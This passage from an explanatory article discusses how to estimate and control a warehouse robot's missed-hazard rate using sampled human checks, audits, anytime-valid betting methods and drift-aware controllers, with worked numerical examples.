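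*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to use labels from such checks. The software assigns each place a known probability of being checked, higher where the model is unsure, and weights each label by the inverse of that probability. The estimate becomes more precise if checks are most likely where the model's errors are largest.

Checking mostly the cases a model is uncertain about can do worse than checking at random if the model is confidently wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used survey data to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. When they trained the model on very little data, its uncertainty estimates were poor, and focusing on cases where it was uncertain did worse than choosing people at random. Their method mixes the two approaches, and moves closer to choosing everyone with equal probability when the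 uncertainty estimates are less trustworthy.

The effect could be large for hazards. Suppose the VLM is unsure about 500 of the 3,000 places, there are 120 misses, and the operator can make 300 checks. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the estimated miss rate over all judgments, in percentage points.

| Rule | Checks where unsure | Checks where confident | Margin if 110 misses are where the VLM is unsure | Margin if 60 are |
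|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 10% | 10% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Mostly where unsure | 50% | 2% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Halfway between | 30% | 6% | 1.3 | 2.1 |

With the second rule, a miss in a place where the VLM was confident counts as 50 misses, so one check can change the estimate a lot. The compromise works at least as well as equal probabilities in both cases. It also gives every place some chance of being checked, which matters for a robot whose VLM often confidently overlooks hazards.

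Robots that ask for help often lack this minimum. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, one version of the robot always asks when its uncertainty is above a limit and never asks below it. Below the limit, the robot gets a label only if a person steps in unprompted, and the weights are right only if the software uses the correct probability of that happening.

### The cost of a check

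OCPQ treats a question as a round with no reward and no coverage. In a warehouse, checking also takes working time. Estimating a 5% miss rate to within two percentage points requires checking about 460 hazards, which means visiting about 2,300 places if one in five contains a hazard. At three minutes per visit, that is about 115 hours of work.

Checking recordings later takes much less time. At 20 seconds each, 2,300 recordings take about 13 hours, and the robot doesn't have to wait for an answer. But a person looking at the same images as the VLM may also miss the clear oil, and by the time someone sees a problem in the recording, the floor may be dry. The operator also needs to settle disagreements by the same rule used for the calibration data.

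The operator can combine the two methods by drawing 2,300 judgments at random for review from recordings and sending an inspector to a random tenth of them soon after the robot has passed. The inspector's findings are then used to correct the quicker reviews from recordings. Both together take about 24 hours, although 230 visits would give only a rough estimate of how many misses the reviewers overlook. The software should choose the visits before anyone looks at the recordings, because a puddle could dry up in the meantime.

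OCPQ also learns more slowly when answers arrive late. If they can arrive up to n judgments late, Skalse and colleagues run n copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets the answer to its last judgment before its next turn. This multiplies the bound on regret by n^(1/3). For a delay of 100 hazards, about a day in the warehouse, the average shortfall after a million hazards could be 0.22 instead of 0.05.

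### Tightening on reports, relaxing on audits

A report can arrive within minutes of a miss, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that the robot is doing well. A random audit takes longer but can show that the miss rate is low. An operator can therefore raise q as soon as any credible report of an underrated hazard arrives, and lower it only when random audits show that the lower threshold is safe.

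*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) gives a method for the second half of this rule. The method starts at the most cautious threshold and, for each lower one, bets that the miss rate is below the target. Each bet starts with a capital of 1, which grows when a checked hazard would have been covered and shrinks when it would have been missed. When the capital reaches 20, the operator can adopt that threshold. If the true miss rate were at or above the target, the capital would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore look at the result every day, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

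With a 5% target and the largest permitted stake, the capital reaches 20 after 59 checked hazards in a row without a miss, but a single miss reduces it to zero. With half that stake, a miss only halves the capital, but reaching 20 takes 116 checked hazards in a row without a miss. If the software checks only some judgments, it divides each miss it finds by the probability that it would check that judgment.

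The guarantee assumes that hazards are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Raising q after a report doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the hazards stay the same, because the robot can't miss more of them with a higher threshold.

In the warehouse, the combined rule would undo the damage caused by counting every unreported judgment as correct. Suppose q has fallen to 0.65, the robot misses 20 hazards a day, and staff report a quarter of them. Each report raises q by 0.0095. If each rise of 0.01 prevents one miss a day, as in the earlier example, misses return to about five a day after five days. The threshold then keeps rising, but more slowly as reports become rarer, until an audit supports lowering it.

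False reports are harder to handle. If staff report 4% of correct judgments as misses, q rises by about 0.036 a day and goes from 0.80 to 1 in five or six days. At ten audited hazards a day, even 59 correct judgments in a row would take six days to collect, so the robot could come to a standstill before any audit allowed q to fall. A practical version would make each rise temporary until someone confirms the report.

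Audit results also go out of date when the site changes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses only checks from a recent window of judgments. The system computes an upper bound on the error rate in that window and operates normally only while the bound is below the target. Otherwise it hands decisions to a person and may go back to an earlier model or retrain. It requests more checks when other signals suggest a change. In tests on medical images, pictures in different styles and synthetic data, it almost never operated normally while the error rate was too high.

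Lamaakal and colleagues say the key condition for the guarantee is uniform sampling from the window, so volunteered reports can't replace random checks. The bound describes the window as a whole, so a new kind of sign that appeared this morning may hardly affect it.

Requiring proof before lowering q makes the robot more cautious than its target. An ordinary one-sided 95% bound on 181 checked hazards stays below 5% only if the robot missed at most four of them, or 2.2%. A robot with a true miss rate of 4% would usually need more than 1,000 checked hazards to show that it meets a 5% target. At ten a day, that takes over three months, and many of those checks would be too old to include in a window short enough to detect a change at the site.
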